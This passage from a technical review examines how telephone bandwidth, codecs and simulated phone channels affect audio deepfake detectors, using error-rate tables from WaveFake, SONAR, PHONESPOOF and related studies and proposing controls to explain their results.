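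The detector's design explains some of its sensitivity. It has two branches, each with its own XLS-R speech network. One receives the waveform, and the other the output of short filters whose weights add up to zero. For example, a filter with weights 0.5, −1 and 0.5 turns the constant samples 1, 1, 1 into 0 and the rapidly alternating samples 1, −1, 1 into 2, so it suppresses low frequencies and keeps high ones. Training makes the outputs of the two branches more similar for human speech and less similar for synthetic speech.

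The researchers chose this design after comparing the energy between 0 and 4 kHz with the energy between 7 and 8 kHz. The two rose and fell together in human speech, with a correlation of about 0.6, while in synthetic speech the correlation was near zero or negative. Narrowband and G.722 calls both remove the upper band, so human speech on those calls would lack the correlation that the detector relies on.

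A further experiment, described on the *SONAR* project page, suggests that much useful evidence remained below 4 kHz. The researchers froze several speech networks and trained a simple linear classifier on their outputs. The classifier's EER was between 26% and 33% when the input contained only frequencies above 4 kHz. When an ordinary XLS-R network received only low frequencies, the classifier needed very little training data, and the researchers call the low-frequency cues "trivially separable". Some of these cues may come from differences between the sources of the genuine and fake clips. Still, unfamiliar input probably accounts for a good part of the errors in the bandwidth test. Where high sampling rates are not available, the researchers recommend retraining or fine-tuning the detector on speech with the bandwidth and compression it will encounter.

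### Discarding the high band on purpose

If a detector cannot rely on the high band after a call, its designers can exclude that band from the start. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried this with two neural networks, ResNet18 and LCNN, in *Low Pass Filtering and Bandwidth Extension for Robust Anti-spoofing Countermeasure*. They trained both on ASVspoof 2019 speech with added noise and reverberation but no codecs, then tested them on clean speech from the same database and on ASVspoof 2021, which contains speech from the same synthesis methods after transmission over telephone and internet-calling links.

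The networks normally received the energy in 80 mel filters. About three quarters of these lie below 4,000 Hz, so Wang and colleagues kept the lowest 60 and dropped the other 20 to discard everything above that frequency. In a second version, they applied a low-pass filter to the waveform and kept all 80 mel filters, the top ones now nearly empty. In a third, they passed the filtered speech through TUNet, a network that generates a new high band from the low one. ResNet18 had these EERs, averaged over three training runs:

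| Input to ResNet18 | Transmitted speech | Clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| Full band | 3.32% | 1.46% |
| Top 20 mel filters dropped | 2.47% | 1.50% |
| Low-pass filter at 4,000 Hz | 3.04% | 1.53% |
| Low-pass filter, then generated high band | 2.54% | 1.45% |

Removing the highest-frequency filters cut the equal error rate (EER) on transmitted speech by about a quarter but did not help on clean speech. Wang and colleagues suggest that transmission distorts high frequencies more because human hearing is less sensitive to them.

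Ignoring a frequency band can improve detection when a codec changes what that band indicates. Suppose a detector adds up points for signs of synthesis. Human speech gets 1 point from the low band and 1 from the high band, for a total of 2, while synthetic speech gets 3 and 4, for a total of 7. If a narrowband codec empties the high band, and the detector gives an empty high band 7 points, the totals become 8 for human speech and 10 for synthetic speech. Human speech on a narrowband line (8) then scores higher than synthetic speech on a wideband line (7), so no single threshold can separate the classes across both kinds of line. If the detector uses only the low band, human speech scores 1 and synthetic speech scores 3 on either line, so a threshold of 2 works for both.

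The LCNN results complicate this explanation. Dropping the top filters lowered the LCNN's EER on transmitted speech from 3.90% to 2.90%, but it also lowered the EER on clean speech by nearly the same proportion, from 2.41% to 1.83%. (The 3.90% is the mean of the three listed runs, which Wang and colleagues print as 4.26%.) The high band apparently hurt this network even without a codec, perhaps because the network had learned details that only the training fakes shared.

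TUNet generates a new high band from the low band alone, so it cannot recover evidence that the low-pass filter removed. It can fill the empty region with something closer to the speech the classifier was trained on. This worked better than the low-pass filter alone and about as well as dropping the top filters, which is far simpler.

Wang and colleagues also varied the cut-off from 20% to 70% of the 8,000 Hz range. Every cut-off tested from 3,200 Hz up gave a lower EER on transmitted speech than the full band did. Since 3,200 Hz is slightly below the upper limit of a classic telephone line, a detector can work well on transmitted speech without frequencies above the telephone range. However, these filters kept the frequencies below 300 Hz, which a classic line removes.

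Most of the advantage disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed silence from the beginning and end of the recordings. On transmitted speech, the EER of the full-band ResNet18 rose from 3.32% to 20.17%, and dropping the top filters reduced it only to 19.91%. Generating the high band reduced it further, to 15.23%. On clean speech without the silences, the full-band version was best, with an EER of 13.06% compared with 18.24% for the version without the top filters.

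So the networks had relied heavily on silence. Silence can be a shortcut, a difference between the genuine and synthetic speech in a dataset that is not a trace of synthesis, such as longer pauses in the genuine recordings. The improvement of a quarter may therefore largely reflect how the networks handled silence on different lines, and a fraud call may not contain the same silences.

### Rounding, filtering and bitrate

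A telephone channel changes more than the bandwidth. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on Proactive and Passive Detection of Deepfake Speech*, applied 17 transmission effects and manipulations separately to ASVspoof 2019 speech. They tested AASIST, a neural network that works on the waveform, and SSL-AASIST, which adds a wav2vec 2.0 front end. Both had learned from ASVspoof 2019 speech. Several of the effects resemble parts of a phone call:

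| Change to the test speech | AASIST EER | SSL-AASIST EER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83% | 0.23% |
| Clipping of the highest peaks | 1.22% | 0.23% |
| Equaliser, up to 12 dB in either direction | 1.75% | 0.23% |
| Compression of loud passages | 9.30% | 1.02% |
| Added background noise | 17.84% | 1.73% |
| Rounding to 8, 16, 24 or 32 bits | 26.15% | 3.31% |
| Opus at 1 to 31 kbit/s | 36.27% | 27.55% |
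| Deletion of 10 to 80 frequency bins | 43.32% | 33.11% |

SSL-AASIST made no more errors when the equaliser made some bands louder and others quieter, but deleting bands raised its EER to 33.11%. This suggests that a handset's uneven frequency response is a much smaller problem than the complete loss of part of the spectrum. However, the test deleted arbitrary bands, whereas a telephone removes the same low and high frequencies from every call.

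The rounding test probably understates the effect of eight-bit samples. Wu and colleagues chose the number of bits at random for each recording. Using 16 bits or more would barely change ordinary speech, so most of the added errors presumably came from the quarter of recordings with eight bits. G.711 also uses eight bits, but its logarithmic steps distort quiet sounds less.

The Opus result probably overstates the error rate for internet calls. Wu and colleagues chose bitrates at random from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31 kbit/s, and the first three are below the 6 kbit/s minimum in the Opus specification. The 27.55% EER also combines all six bitrates, so it does not show at which bitrate the errors began.

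*Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* tests each bitrate separately. For every utterance, the researchers picked MP3, AAC or Opus at random and compressed the speech to 96, 48, 24 or 12 kbit/s. They also applied seven neural codecs. On ASVspoof 2019, the seven detectors had these EERs, in percent:

| Detector | Original | 96 kbit/s | 48 kbit/s | 24 kbit/s | 12 kbit/s | Neural codecs, average |
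|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R-2B | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 4.28 | 15.72 | 30.23 |
| XLS-R-SLS | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 3.59 | 7.33 | 6.21 |
| MMS-300M | 0.69 | 0.87 | 1.74 | 4.88 | 18.34 | 29.47 |
| AASIST | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.01 | 2.30 | 13.13 | 7.54 |
| CLAD | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.23 | 2.27 | 4.09 | 6.94 |
| RawNet2 with RawBoost | 3.81 | 3.77 | 3.75 | 3.79 | 4.42 | 9.28 |
| W2V2-AASIST | 3.81 | 3.90 | 6.38 | 6.21 | 14.87 | 17.59 |

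Compression at 96 kbit/s made almost no difference. Most detectors became much less accurate as the bitrate fell from 24 to 12 kbit/s. CLAD and RawNet2, which had been trained on data that included distorted speech, were less accurate than most of the others on the original recordings but had the lowest EERs at 12 kbit/s. Detector rankings on clean speech therefore may not hold for a low-bitrate channel.

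*SONAR* also reports little change at moderate bitrates. MP3 at 64 kbit/s and Opus at 32 kbit/s shifted the detector's estimated probabilities by at most 0.1. A shift of that size can change a decision only when the original probability was close to the threshold.

The 12 kbit/s column is the closest to mobile telephony, because GSM full rate uses 13 kbit/s and AMR at most 12.2. But MP3 and AAC are not telephone codecs, and encoders usually discard high frequencies at such low rates, so the test changes the bandwidth along with the bitrate. G.711, by contrast, uses 64 kbit/s for speech that contains nothing above 4,000 Hz. Mixing three codecs also creates the threshold problem from the worked example, because each codec may shift the scores by a different amount.

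The same compression can have quite different effects on another dataset. On the FoR dataset, XLS-R-2B's error rate rose from 1.01% on the original recordings to 35.67% at 12 kbit/s, while AASIST's fell from 44.13% to 16.12% after compression to 96 kbit/s. Such light compression can hardly have added evidence of synthesis, so it more likely removed some property of the files that had caused AASIST's errors.

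### Neural codecs

Ordinary telephone networks use none of the seven neural codecs in the last column. These codecs had a smaller average effect on AASIST and XLS-R-SLS than conventional codecs at 12 kbit/s.

Neural codecs did much more harm to XLS-R-2B, MMS-300M and W2V2-AASIST, which had been trained with codec-processed human speech labelled as fake. On FoR, the average EER of XLS-R-2B under neural codecs was 51.2%, about the same as guessing. The effect also varied widely between codecs. On ASVspoof 2019, XLS-R-SLS had an EER of 0.52% with DAC and 18.59% with WavTokenizer.

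The researchers trained an XLS-R detector on pairs of original and coded speech to make it less sensitive to codecs. They gave both versions the same label and penalised differences between the detector's internal representations of them. When training included all seven codecs, the average EER on coded FoR speech fell from 41.93% to 9.82%.

On In-the-Wild, however, the average EER for coded speech hardly changed, from 23.53% to 23.44%, while the EER for the original recordings rose from 8.28% to 18.04%. The gap between the two shrank mainly because the detector became worse on the originals.

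### Which class a codec changes

A codec can make human speech look synthetic or synthetic speech look human, and a single EER for coded speech combines both effects. Kim and colleagues developed a mixed-pair protocol to separate them. They scored every recording before and after coding and calculated three EERs. The full EER compares coded human speech with coded synthetic speech. H₁ compares coded human speech with clean synthetic speech, and H₂ compares clean human speech with coded synthetic speech.

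Suppose that a detector gives four clean human recordings scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, and four clean synthetic recordings scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, where higher means more synthetic. A codec then adds 45 points to the human recordings and 8 to the synthetic ones:

| Comparison | Human scores | Synthetic scores | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 0% |
| Full: both coded | 55, 65, 75, 85 | 68, 78, 88, 98 | 25% |
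| H₁: only human speech coded | 55, 65, 75, 85 | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 50% |
| H₂: only synthetic speech coded | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 68, 78, 88, 98 | 0% |

The high H₁ and low H₂ show that the codec mainly shifted the scores of human speech towards those of synthetic speech. The two values do not add up to the full EER because each comparison has its own threshold. A bank that kept a threshold of 50 set on clean speech would flag all four human callers after coding, although the full EER is only 25%.

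Kim and colleagues found this pattern in DAC and EnCodec at low bitrates, using AASIST as the detector. H₁ was high and fell as the bitrate rose, while H₂ stayed low. X-Codec, a neural codec designed to preserve the meaning of speech, had a low H₁ and a persistently high H₂, so it mainly made synthetic speech harder to recognise.

H₂ can be low even if the vocoder's artefacts did not survive. If a codec removes them and adds its own, a detector may still score the synthetic recordings as synthetic.

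AASIST represents each recording as 160 numbers. To see which way coding shifted these representations, Kim and colleagues averaged them separately for clean human and clean synthetic speech, drew a line between the two averages, and measured where each coded recording fell along it. DAC at 0.5 kbit/s moved human speech close to the synthetic recordings but barely moved synthetic speech towards the human ones.

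The full EER at this rate was 25.74% for RawNet2 and 63.47% for AASIST. An EER above 50% means that AASIST tended to rate coded human speech as more synthetic than coded fakes. Kim and colleagues then added small trainable layers to DAC and trained them to preserve the evidence AASIST uses. At the same bitrate, the EER fell to 13.66% for AASIST and to 13.20% for RawNet2, which was not used in that training. The bitrate alone had therefore not made detection impossible.

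A bank cannot modify the codecs in a telephone network, but it could run the same comparisons on them. If GSM or AMR produced a high H₁, the bank should expect more false alarms from genuine callers. Kim and colleagues applied the mixed pairs only to neural codecs, so their results don't show whether GSM or AMR would do this.

### First-formant statistics

Another approach is to look for measurements that a codec barely changes. Sukhdeve and colleagues found four among the 36 in their classifier: the average frequency, bandwidth and variability of the first formant (the lowest resonance of the vocal tract), and its ratio to the second formant. In clean speech, the first formant averaged 666 Hz for human recordings and 553 Hz for synthetic ones, both well inside the phone band.

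The EER rose from 9.5% to 23.5% for all 36 features and from 17.0% to 22.9% for the four formant features, but codecs caused only part of the rise. The lower figures come from development data with synthesis methods that were also in the training data, while the higher ones involve both new methods and codecs. On uncompressed speech from the new methods, the EERs were already 18.0% and 21.6%, so codecs added about 5.5 points for the full set and 1.3 points for the formant features.

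The separate conditions show where the full set lost its advantage:

| Condition | All 36 features | Four formant features |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| G.722 (wideband) | 18.2% | 22.4% |
| Opus (wideband) | 20.8% | 21.8% |
| GSM (narrowband) | 24.1% | 22.3% |
| G.711 A-law (narrowband) | 25.0% | 23.1% |
| G.711 mu-law (narrowband) | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| Public telephone network (narrowband) | 31.1% | 21.6% |

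The full set was more accurate than the formant features in all three 16 kHz conditions and less accurate in all four narrowband ones. Its EER varied by 13.1 points, and theirs by 3.4. Bit rate predicted the damage poorly. GSM sends about a fifth as many bits as G.711, yet both classifiers made fewer errors on GSM speech.

Although the formant classifier is stable, its error rate is high. At an EER of 22.9%, it would flag about 229 of every 1,000 genuine callers and accept the same share of fakes as genuine. On In-the-Wild, its EER was 34.7%. Its four features are also largely redundant, since a single combination of them accounts for 79% of their variance. Sukhdeve and colleagues recommend using the classifier to help explain a decision, not as a detector on its own.

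Sukhdeve and colleagues also compared their formant-based detector with AASIST, which had an EER of 30.7% on the transmitted speech after they retrained it. The retrained AASIST did badly even without a codec, with an EER of 23.7% on the uncompressed part of the 2021 set, compared with 1.73% on the clean 2019 test set. They attribute this to unseen synthesis methods, but Wang and colleagues note that the 2019 test set contains the same methods. Wu and colleagues measured an EER of 8.15% on the 2021 set with the publicly released AASIST and 0.84% with SSL-AASIST. The formant features vary little between codecs, but a strong neural detector can be far more accurate on the same benchmark.

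Even formant measurements depend on frequencies outside the formant's range. When Sukhdeve and colleagues resampled speech from 16 to 8 kHz and back without any codec, the measured average of the first formant shifted by about 29%, presumably of the gap between human and synthetic speech. Their software looks for five resonances below 5,500 Hz, but resampling removes everything above 4,000 Hz, so the software may place all five differently, including the lowest. In separate tests on matched recordings, G.711 reduced the gap between human and synthetic speech by 13% to 51%, depending on the feature, while MP3 and AAC reduced it by only 1% to 10% for most features. They therefore advise less confidence in these features on narrowband calls.

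## A software phone simulation: the near-perfect WaveFake result

In most of the controlled tests, detectors made more errors on narrowband or heavily compressed speech than on the originals. Frank and Schönherr's LFCC detectors made fewer. Seven of them, all trained on clean English audio, had EERs between 4.3% and 22.0% on clean Japanese speech from the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder. After a software phone simulation was applied to that speech, their EERs were at most 0.3%. RawNet2 networks trained on the same English audio mostly got worse, and some tended to score synthetic speech as more likely to be human than real human speech.

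### Two speakers, seven vocoders

The recordings come from two women. LJSPEECH contains 13,100 English clips, about 24 hours, recorded with a MacBook Pro's microphone. For Japanese, Frank and Schönherr used 5,000 sentences from the JSUT corpus, about 6.7 hours. A native speaker read them in an anechoic room (one built to absorb echoes). Moving from LJSPEECH to JSUT changes the speaker, language, microphone and room at once.

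WaveFake passed the LJSPEECH clips through seven vocoders and the Japanese sentences through two, Multi-band MelGAN and Parallel WaveGAN. It also includes a set of sentences that the LJSPEECH reader never recorded. A text-to-speech network turned 16,283 phrases from the Common Voice collection into mel spectrograms, and a Parallel WaveGAN trained on LJSPEECH turned the spectrograms into audio. The ten sets total 117,985 generated clips, or about 196 hours.

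Frank and Schönherr's record for an earlier release, version 1.2.0, lists 104,885 clips. That is 13,100 fewer, exactly the number in one vocoded copy of LJSPEECH, so anyone who repeats the experiment with that version will probably be missing a vocoder.

### Training with one vocoder left out

Frank and Schönherr trained each detector on the human LJSPEECH clips and on copies from six of the seven vocoders, leaving out a different vocoder each time. This gave them seven LFCC detectors and seven RawNet2 networks. They raised the number of clusters in each Gaussian mixture model from 128 to 256, because six vocoders are harder to describe than one. They also cut silences longer than two seconds. None of the training speech went through the phone simulation.

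WaveFake then simulated a phone recording for three test sets: the English text-to-speech set and the two Japanese sets. The paper calls the detectors "out-of-distribution" models, but these test sets use only two vocoders, and five of the seven detectors were trained on English speech from both. Only three of the 21 combinations of detector and test set involve a vocoder the detector was not trained on. The LFCC detectors had EERs of 0.1% or less in those three, so leaving the vocoder out of training made no visible difference.

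Frank and Schönherr also report no simulated calls using speech from MelGAN or its larger version, the hardest material to detect. On clean speech, the LFCC detectors had EERs of 17.6% to 23.1% on MelGAN and 10.5% to 16.4% on the larger version, even when the training data included them.

### Error rates before and after the simulation

For the LFCC detectors, the EERs on clean and then simulated speech were as follows, in percent:

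| Vocoder left out of training | English text-to-speech | Japanese, Multi-band MelGAN | Japanese, Parallel WaveGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelGAN | 0.6 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 0.1 | 6.7 → 0.3 |
| MelGAN, large version | 0.9 → 0.0 | 1.3 → 0.2 | 4.3 → 0.2 |
| Full-band MelGAN | 0.3 → 0.1 | 8.4 → 0.3 | 22.0 → 0.2 |
| Multi-band MelGAN | 0.2 → 0.0 | 5.8 → 0.1 | 14.1 → 0.2 |
| HiFi-GAN | 0.4 → 0.6 | 2.0 → 0.3 | 6.1 → 0.3 |
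| WaveGlow | 0.8 → 0.0 | 3.1 → 0.1 | 7.8 → 0.3 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 0.5 → 0.0 | 3.3 → 0.0 | 10.1 → 0.1 |

The EER fell in 20 of the 21 cases. The exception was the detector trained without HiFi-GAN, whose EER rose from 0.4% to 0.6% on the English set. That 0.6% is the highest value in the table, although Frank and Schönherr give the highest as 0.003 (0.3%) in the text. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion. The English set had little room for improvement, so the change on the Japanese sets is more interesting. On the Japanese Parallel WaveGAN set, the average EER over the seven detectors fell from 10.2% to 0.2%.

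The 21 results are not independent, because any two of the detectors share five of their six training vocoders, and all of their human training speech comes from the same woman. The tests are also fairly small. Frank and Schönherr held out 20% of the data for testing, which would be 1,000 Japanese sentences per class. An EER of 0.3% would then correspond to about three errors in each class.

RawNet2 behaved quite differently:

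| Vocoder left out of training | English text-to-speech | Japanese, Multi-band MelGAN | Japanese, Parallel WaveGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MelGAN | 1.9 → 14.4 | 0.0 → 6.5 | 0.0 → 15.9 |
| MelGAN, large version | 2.0 → 54.9 | 98.5 → 89.8 | 99.6 → 83.5 |
| Full-band MelGAN | 2.6 → 35.7 | 9.2 → 84.2 | 8.8 → 74.0 |
| Multi-band MelGAN | 8.9 → 20.1 | 86.0 → 2.8 | 75.8 → 0.8 |
| HiFi-GAN | 4.4 → 18.0 | 0.1 → 91.5 | 0.1 → 93.7 |
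| WaveGlow | 0.5 → 33.0 | 82.8 → 91.1 | 90.4 → 93.2 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 4.4 → 20.1 | 4.7 → 2.8 | 12.3 → 0.8 |

The simulation made every network worse on the English set. On the Japanese sets, eight EERs rose and six fell. The network trained without HiFi-GAN went from classifying almost every clip correctly to classifying almost every clip incorrectly.

The tables above match detectors by name, because Frank and Schönherr list them in one order in the rows of the clean tables and in another in the columns of the phone tables. But four of the seven names may be wrong. In an earlier experiment with one training vocoder per detector, the results as labelled show the RawNet2 trained on WaveGlow with an EER of 31.6% on WaveGlow and 0.1% on Parallel WaveGAN. It would be very strange for a network to fail on the only vocoder it had trained on and succeed on another. Swapping those two column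 headings removes the oddity, and swapping Full-band and Multi-band MelGAN removes a similar one. The phone tables use the same column order, so they may contain the same mistake.

The results for Multi-band MelGAN and Parallel WaveGAN in the simulated RawNet2 tests are also identical, at 20.1%, 2.8% and 0.8%. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to produce identical results in three tests, so one column is probably an accidental copy of the other. The largest improvement in the table, from 86.0% to 2.8%, is therefore doubtful.

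The main findings do not depend on the labels. The LFCC detectors had EERs near zero in every column. On the English set, RawNet2's lowest EER on simulated phone audio (14.4%) is above its highest EER on clean audio (8.9%), so every RawNet2 network did worse on the simulated audio, however the columns are matched.

### Shifted scores and reversed scores

As in the earlier example with ten recordings, a channel that shifts every score equally leaves the EER unchanged but can make an existing threshold unsuitable. Even a detector with an EER of zero can fail completely in this way. Suppose that it uses a single measurement x, which averages 2 in human speech and 0 in synthetic speech. It models each class as a bell curve with a variance of 1. The score, the difference between the two log-likelihoods, is then

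Λ(x) = −(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2

and a high score speaks for a human. Now let a phone channel lower x by 6 in every recording, which lowers every score by 12:

| | Human scores | Synthetic scores | EER | False alarm rate at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −4, −3, −2, −1 | 0% | 0% |
| After the call | −11, −10, −9, −8 | −16, −15, −14, −13 | 0% | 100% |

A bank that kept the threshold at 0 would flag every genuine caller. If the channel raised x by 6 instead, it would accept every fake. Frank and Schönherr give only EERs for the simulated calls, so their results are compatible with either failure.

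A constant shift can also reverse the ranking. If the synthetic class has a variance of 2 instead of 1, the score becomes

Λ(x) = −(x − 2)²/2 + x²/4 + 0.35

On clean audio, a typical human recording (x = 2) scores 1.35 and a typical synthetic one (x = 0) scores −1.65. A channel that adds 6 to x moves the human recording to 8, where it scores −1.65, and the synthetic one to 6, where it scores 1.35. The measurements are still 2 apart, but the scores swap because both recordings now lie far outside the training data, where the wider bell curve assigns more probability, and the human recording lies further out.

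Like a model that fits bell curves, a neural network such as RawNet2 can respond unexpectedly to input unlike its training data. The network trained without HiFi-GAN had an EER of 93.7% on simulated Japanese speech from Parallel WaveGAN. Reversing the sign of every score would reduce the EER to 6.3%, so the classes were still easy to tell apart. But a bank would need labelled phone recordings to know that the scores needed reversing.

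The phone simulation did not cause all the reversals. Three of the seven networks had EERs above 75% on both sets of clean Japanese speech, which Frank and Schönherr attribute to overfitting. On simulated English speech, most of the RawNet2 errors are not reversals. The highest EER there was 54.9%, close to guessing, so that network's scores barely separated real speech from fake.

### The unknown processing chain

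Frank and Schönherr write that they "emulate a phone recording" but do not specify the filter, the codec, any noise, or the sampling rate of the output. The README for their released code documents scripts for computing statistics, training, evaluation and attribution, but none of the documented options applies a phone simulation. The simulation could still be somewhere in the code, or they may have processed the files separately.

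PyTorch's *Audio Data Augmentation*, a tutorial for the torchaudio library, illustrates what such a chain can involve. Starting with speech at 16 kHz, it takes these steps:

1. It combines the speech with the recorded echo of a room.
2. It adds background noise at a nominal signal-to-noise ratio of 8 decibels.
3. It applies a low-pass filter at 4,000 Hz.
4. It evens out the volume with a compander, which makes quiet passages louder relative to loud ones.
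5. It lowers the sampling rate to 8 kHz.
6. It encodes and decodes the result with GSM.

The script multiplies the speech by a factor based on e^(8/10), so speech has about 2.23 times the amplitude of the noise. This is a ratio of 20 × log₁₀(2.23) ≈ 7 decibels, so the noise is slightly louder than labelled. The compander maps an input at −30 decibels to −10 and one at −5 to −8, shrinking a 25-decibel difference to 2. No step removes the frequencies below 300 Hz, which a classic telephone line would not carry.

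Frank and Schönherr used torchaudio for their models, but so do many researchers, and neither their paper nor the README links the experiment to this recipe. They also list noise and room responses among the disturbances that detectors should still be tested against. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that their simulation left out at least the recipe's first two steps.

### Why might a phone simulation help?

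The simplest explanation is that the vocoders leave enough artefacts in the phone band, even though the most conspicuous ones lie above it. If Frank and Schönherr processed real and synthetic speech the same way, and nothing else distinguished the two sets of files, the LFCC results show that considerable evidence of synthesis survived the phone simulation.

However, survival cannot explain the improvement. Sending human and synthetic speech through the same channel can't add information about which is which, because an ideal detector could run the simulation on the clean recording. The best possible error rate therefore stays the same or rises. If an actual detector's error rate falls from 10.2% to 0.2%, either the detector made poor use of the clean recordings or the processing treated the two classes differently.

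A detector may perform poorly on clean recordings because it relies on variation unrelated to synthesis. LJSPEECH and JSUT differ in microphone and room, and some of that difference presumably lies above 4,000 Hz. A detector that learned the upper spectrum of one woman's recordings could easily misjudge another's. A low-pass filter removes this source of error. Wang and colleagues also lowered the EER on transmitted speech by discarding the upper band, but only by about a quarter, and they had retrained their networks on the reduced input. In the WaveFake simulation, the average EER on Japanese Parallel WaveGAN speech fell by 98% without retraining.

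An LFCC detector also does not ignore an empty band, because every coefficient depends on all the filters. If a channel lowers the log energy in the upper half of K filters by D, coefficient r (for r of 1 or more) changes by about

Δc_r ≈ D × K × sin(πr/2) / (πr)

With 20 filters and D = 5, coefficient 1 rises by about 32, coefficient 2 stays the same, and coefficient 3 falls by about 11. The mixture models would then be scoring recordings unlike any in their training data. This shift might preserve the ranking, as in the example with equal variances, or reverse it. Removing misleading variation is therefore a plausible explanation only if emptying the band happened to move the scores of both classes by similar amounts.

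A sampling-rate mismatch could also have affected the result. The detectors expected 16,000 samples per second, while phone simulations often produce 8,000. If the software did not convert the audio back, every frequency would appear doubled, and the phone band from 300 to 3,400 Hz would fall in the filters from 600 to 6,800 Hz. RawNet2's input of four seconds, or 64,000 samples, would cover eight seconds of the call. An average Japanese sentence of 4.8 seconds would have only 38,400 samples, so the software would pad it instead of trimming it. The two types of detector could respond very differently to these changes. Frank and Schönherr do not report the sampling rate after the simulation, so readers cannot rule out a mismatch from the published tables.

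The detector may also have relied on shortcuts, which are differences between the human and synthetic clips that the vocoder didn't cause. In the Japanese sets, both kinds of clip contain the same sentences from the same speaker, so neither the words nor the voice can explain the result. But Frank and Schönherr prepared each vocoder's input with the scripts from its own software package. If a script changed the volume or trimmed silences, the generated files would differ from the human ones in those ways too, and a compander or codec might make the difference easier for an LFCC detector to pick up. In the English set, the words could also be a shortcut, because nobody recorded the reader saying the new phrases and the human clips must therefore contain different words.

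This problem would be more serious if only the synthetic clips went through the simulation. Frank and Schönherr write that they emulated a phone recording for the "three test data set", and elsewhere they use "data sets" for collections of generated clips. They may well have processed both classes, which is the natural design. But if the human clips stayed clean, the test would correspond to what Kim and colleagues call H₂, a comparison of clean human speech with coded synthetic speech. The detectors could then reach a near-zero EER by treating a missing upper band as a sign of synthesis. This cue would fail on a real narrowband line, where genuine callers' speech lacks that band too.

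### Why did RawNet2 respond differently?

RawNet2 works on the waveform and can use phase, which LFCCs discard. In *Phase perturbation improves channel robustness for speech spoofing countermeasures*, Zang, Zhang and Duan (2023) hypothesise that communication networks often use codecs that encode only magnitude and heavily alter phase, and that leading detectors rely on phase to recognise synthetic speech. If so, a channel could destroy the evidence that RawNet2 uses and leave much of the evidence in the LFCCs intact, which would explain the contrast between them.

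Whether this applies to WaveFake depends on which codec, if any, the simulation used, which is unknown. GSM alters the waveform far more than G.711 does. Lost phase would also not explain why RawNet2 already ranked some clean Japanese speech backwards.

A change in volume could also contribute. If a compander multiplies all the samples in a frame by the same factor, it adds the same constant to the logarithm of every filter's energy. This constant cancels out of every cepstral coefficient except the one at r = 0, so 19 of the 20 LFCCs stay the same, while the whole waveform that RawNet2 receives changes. Both explanations fit the direction of the results, and the published numbers are not enough to tell them apart.

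### Controls that would separate the explanations

The published results exclude two simple readings: that the simulation removed every difference between the classes, and that surviving artefacts alone caused the improvement. To choose between the remaining explanations, researchers would need to change one thing at a time. Klein, Tak and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Telephony Transmission on Source Tracing of Audio Deepfakes*, took this approach to a related task, identifying the method that generated a fake, and measured the effects of lower bandwidth and of codecs separately. For WaveFake, the useful controls would include these:

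| Control | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Score all four pairings of clean and simulated human and synthetic speech | If the EER is near zero only when the synthetic clips alone are simulated, the detectors recognise the channel |
| Retrain the detectors on clean speech with LFCCs from 300 to 3,400 Hz only | A near-zero EER on clean Japanese speech would mean that the phone band is sufficient and that other frequencies had misled the detectors |
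| Apply the filter, compander, resampling and codec one at a time | The step at which the EER falls shows which change helped |
| Convert the simulated speech back to 16 kHz and check the rate before computing features | If the improvement disappears, it came from a mismatch in the sampling rate |
| Give human clips the same trimming, volume changes and file conversion as the generated ones, without a vocoder | If detectors call these clips synthetic, they respond to file handling |
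| Keep the threshold from clean speech | The false alarm and missed detection rates show whether the scores shifted |

The four pairings would be the easiest place to start because they need no new training. They would also show which class's scores shifted in the reversed RawNet2 results. Retraining on the phone band is the most direct test of whether the vocoder artefacts there are enough for detection, provided that the human and generated files were otherwise processed the same way. Adding MelGAN speech and more human speakers would then show whether the result extends beyond the easier vocoders and one Japanese voice.

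### The caveats in the original study

Frank and Schönherr note that they examined only a simulated setting and that LJSPEECH has only one speaker. They call the results encouraging, with "much room for improvement", and recommend further tests with noise, room responses, playback over the air and deliberate attempts to fool the detector. Their university, Ruhr-Universität Bochum (2021), presented the detection algorithms as a starting point for other researchers.

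The WaveFake paper treats the phone test as "first evidence" that its dataset can predict real-world performance. Showing this would require comparing the simulated results with real calls, which the study does not include. The paper's suggestion that Gaussian mixture models might have an advantage in real-life settings has the same weakness, because it rests partly on the phone test.

Later work gives little reason to expect near-perfect detection on phone calls in general. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios*, report that existing detectors often struggle with codec compression and transmission effects. Delgado and colleagues say that many detectors fail in real use mainly because raw synthetic audio differs from audio that has passed through a communication channel.

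## Benchmarks transmitted over telephone and conferencing systems

Frank and Schönherr simulated phone calls, so their near-zero error rates apply only to a simulation. Researchers who sent recordings through real telephone and conferencing systems report EERs from about 1% to about 50%. The channel explains only part of that range. The choice of human speech, and even the silence around it, can affect the EER more than the channel does.

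### Emulated and recorded calls in PHONESPOOF

*Phonespoof* contains fake English and Russian speech sent over telephone lines. The researchers took some of it from earlier ASVspoof challenges and generated more with speech services from Google, Yandex, IBM and other companies. Two systems recorded the received audio: Smart Logger II, which registers phone calls, and Smart Caller, which delivers automated voice messages. The fake speech from ASVspoof 2015 alone fills 362 hours on Smart Logger II and 857 hours on Smart Caller.

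The researchers also built two emulations. One is pure software, which lowers the sampling rate to 8 kHz and applies the GSM full-rate codec without any packet loss. For the other, a sound device recorded the speech after two metres of telephone cable, so there was real hardware but no network. They then trained and tested detectors across these conditions:

| Training speech | Test speech | EER |
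|---|---|---|
| Software emulation | Cable emulation | 10.98% |
| Cable emulation | Cable emulation | 7.79% |
| Cable emulation | Calls on Smart Logger II | 26.85% |
| Calls on Smart Logger II | Cable emulation | 49.90% |

The two emulations were fairly interchangeable, but a detector trained on the cable emulation had an EER more than three times as high on recorded calls. A detector trained on recorded calls did no better than guessing on the cable emulation. The researchers concluded that emulation does not quite match real telephone attacks.

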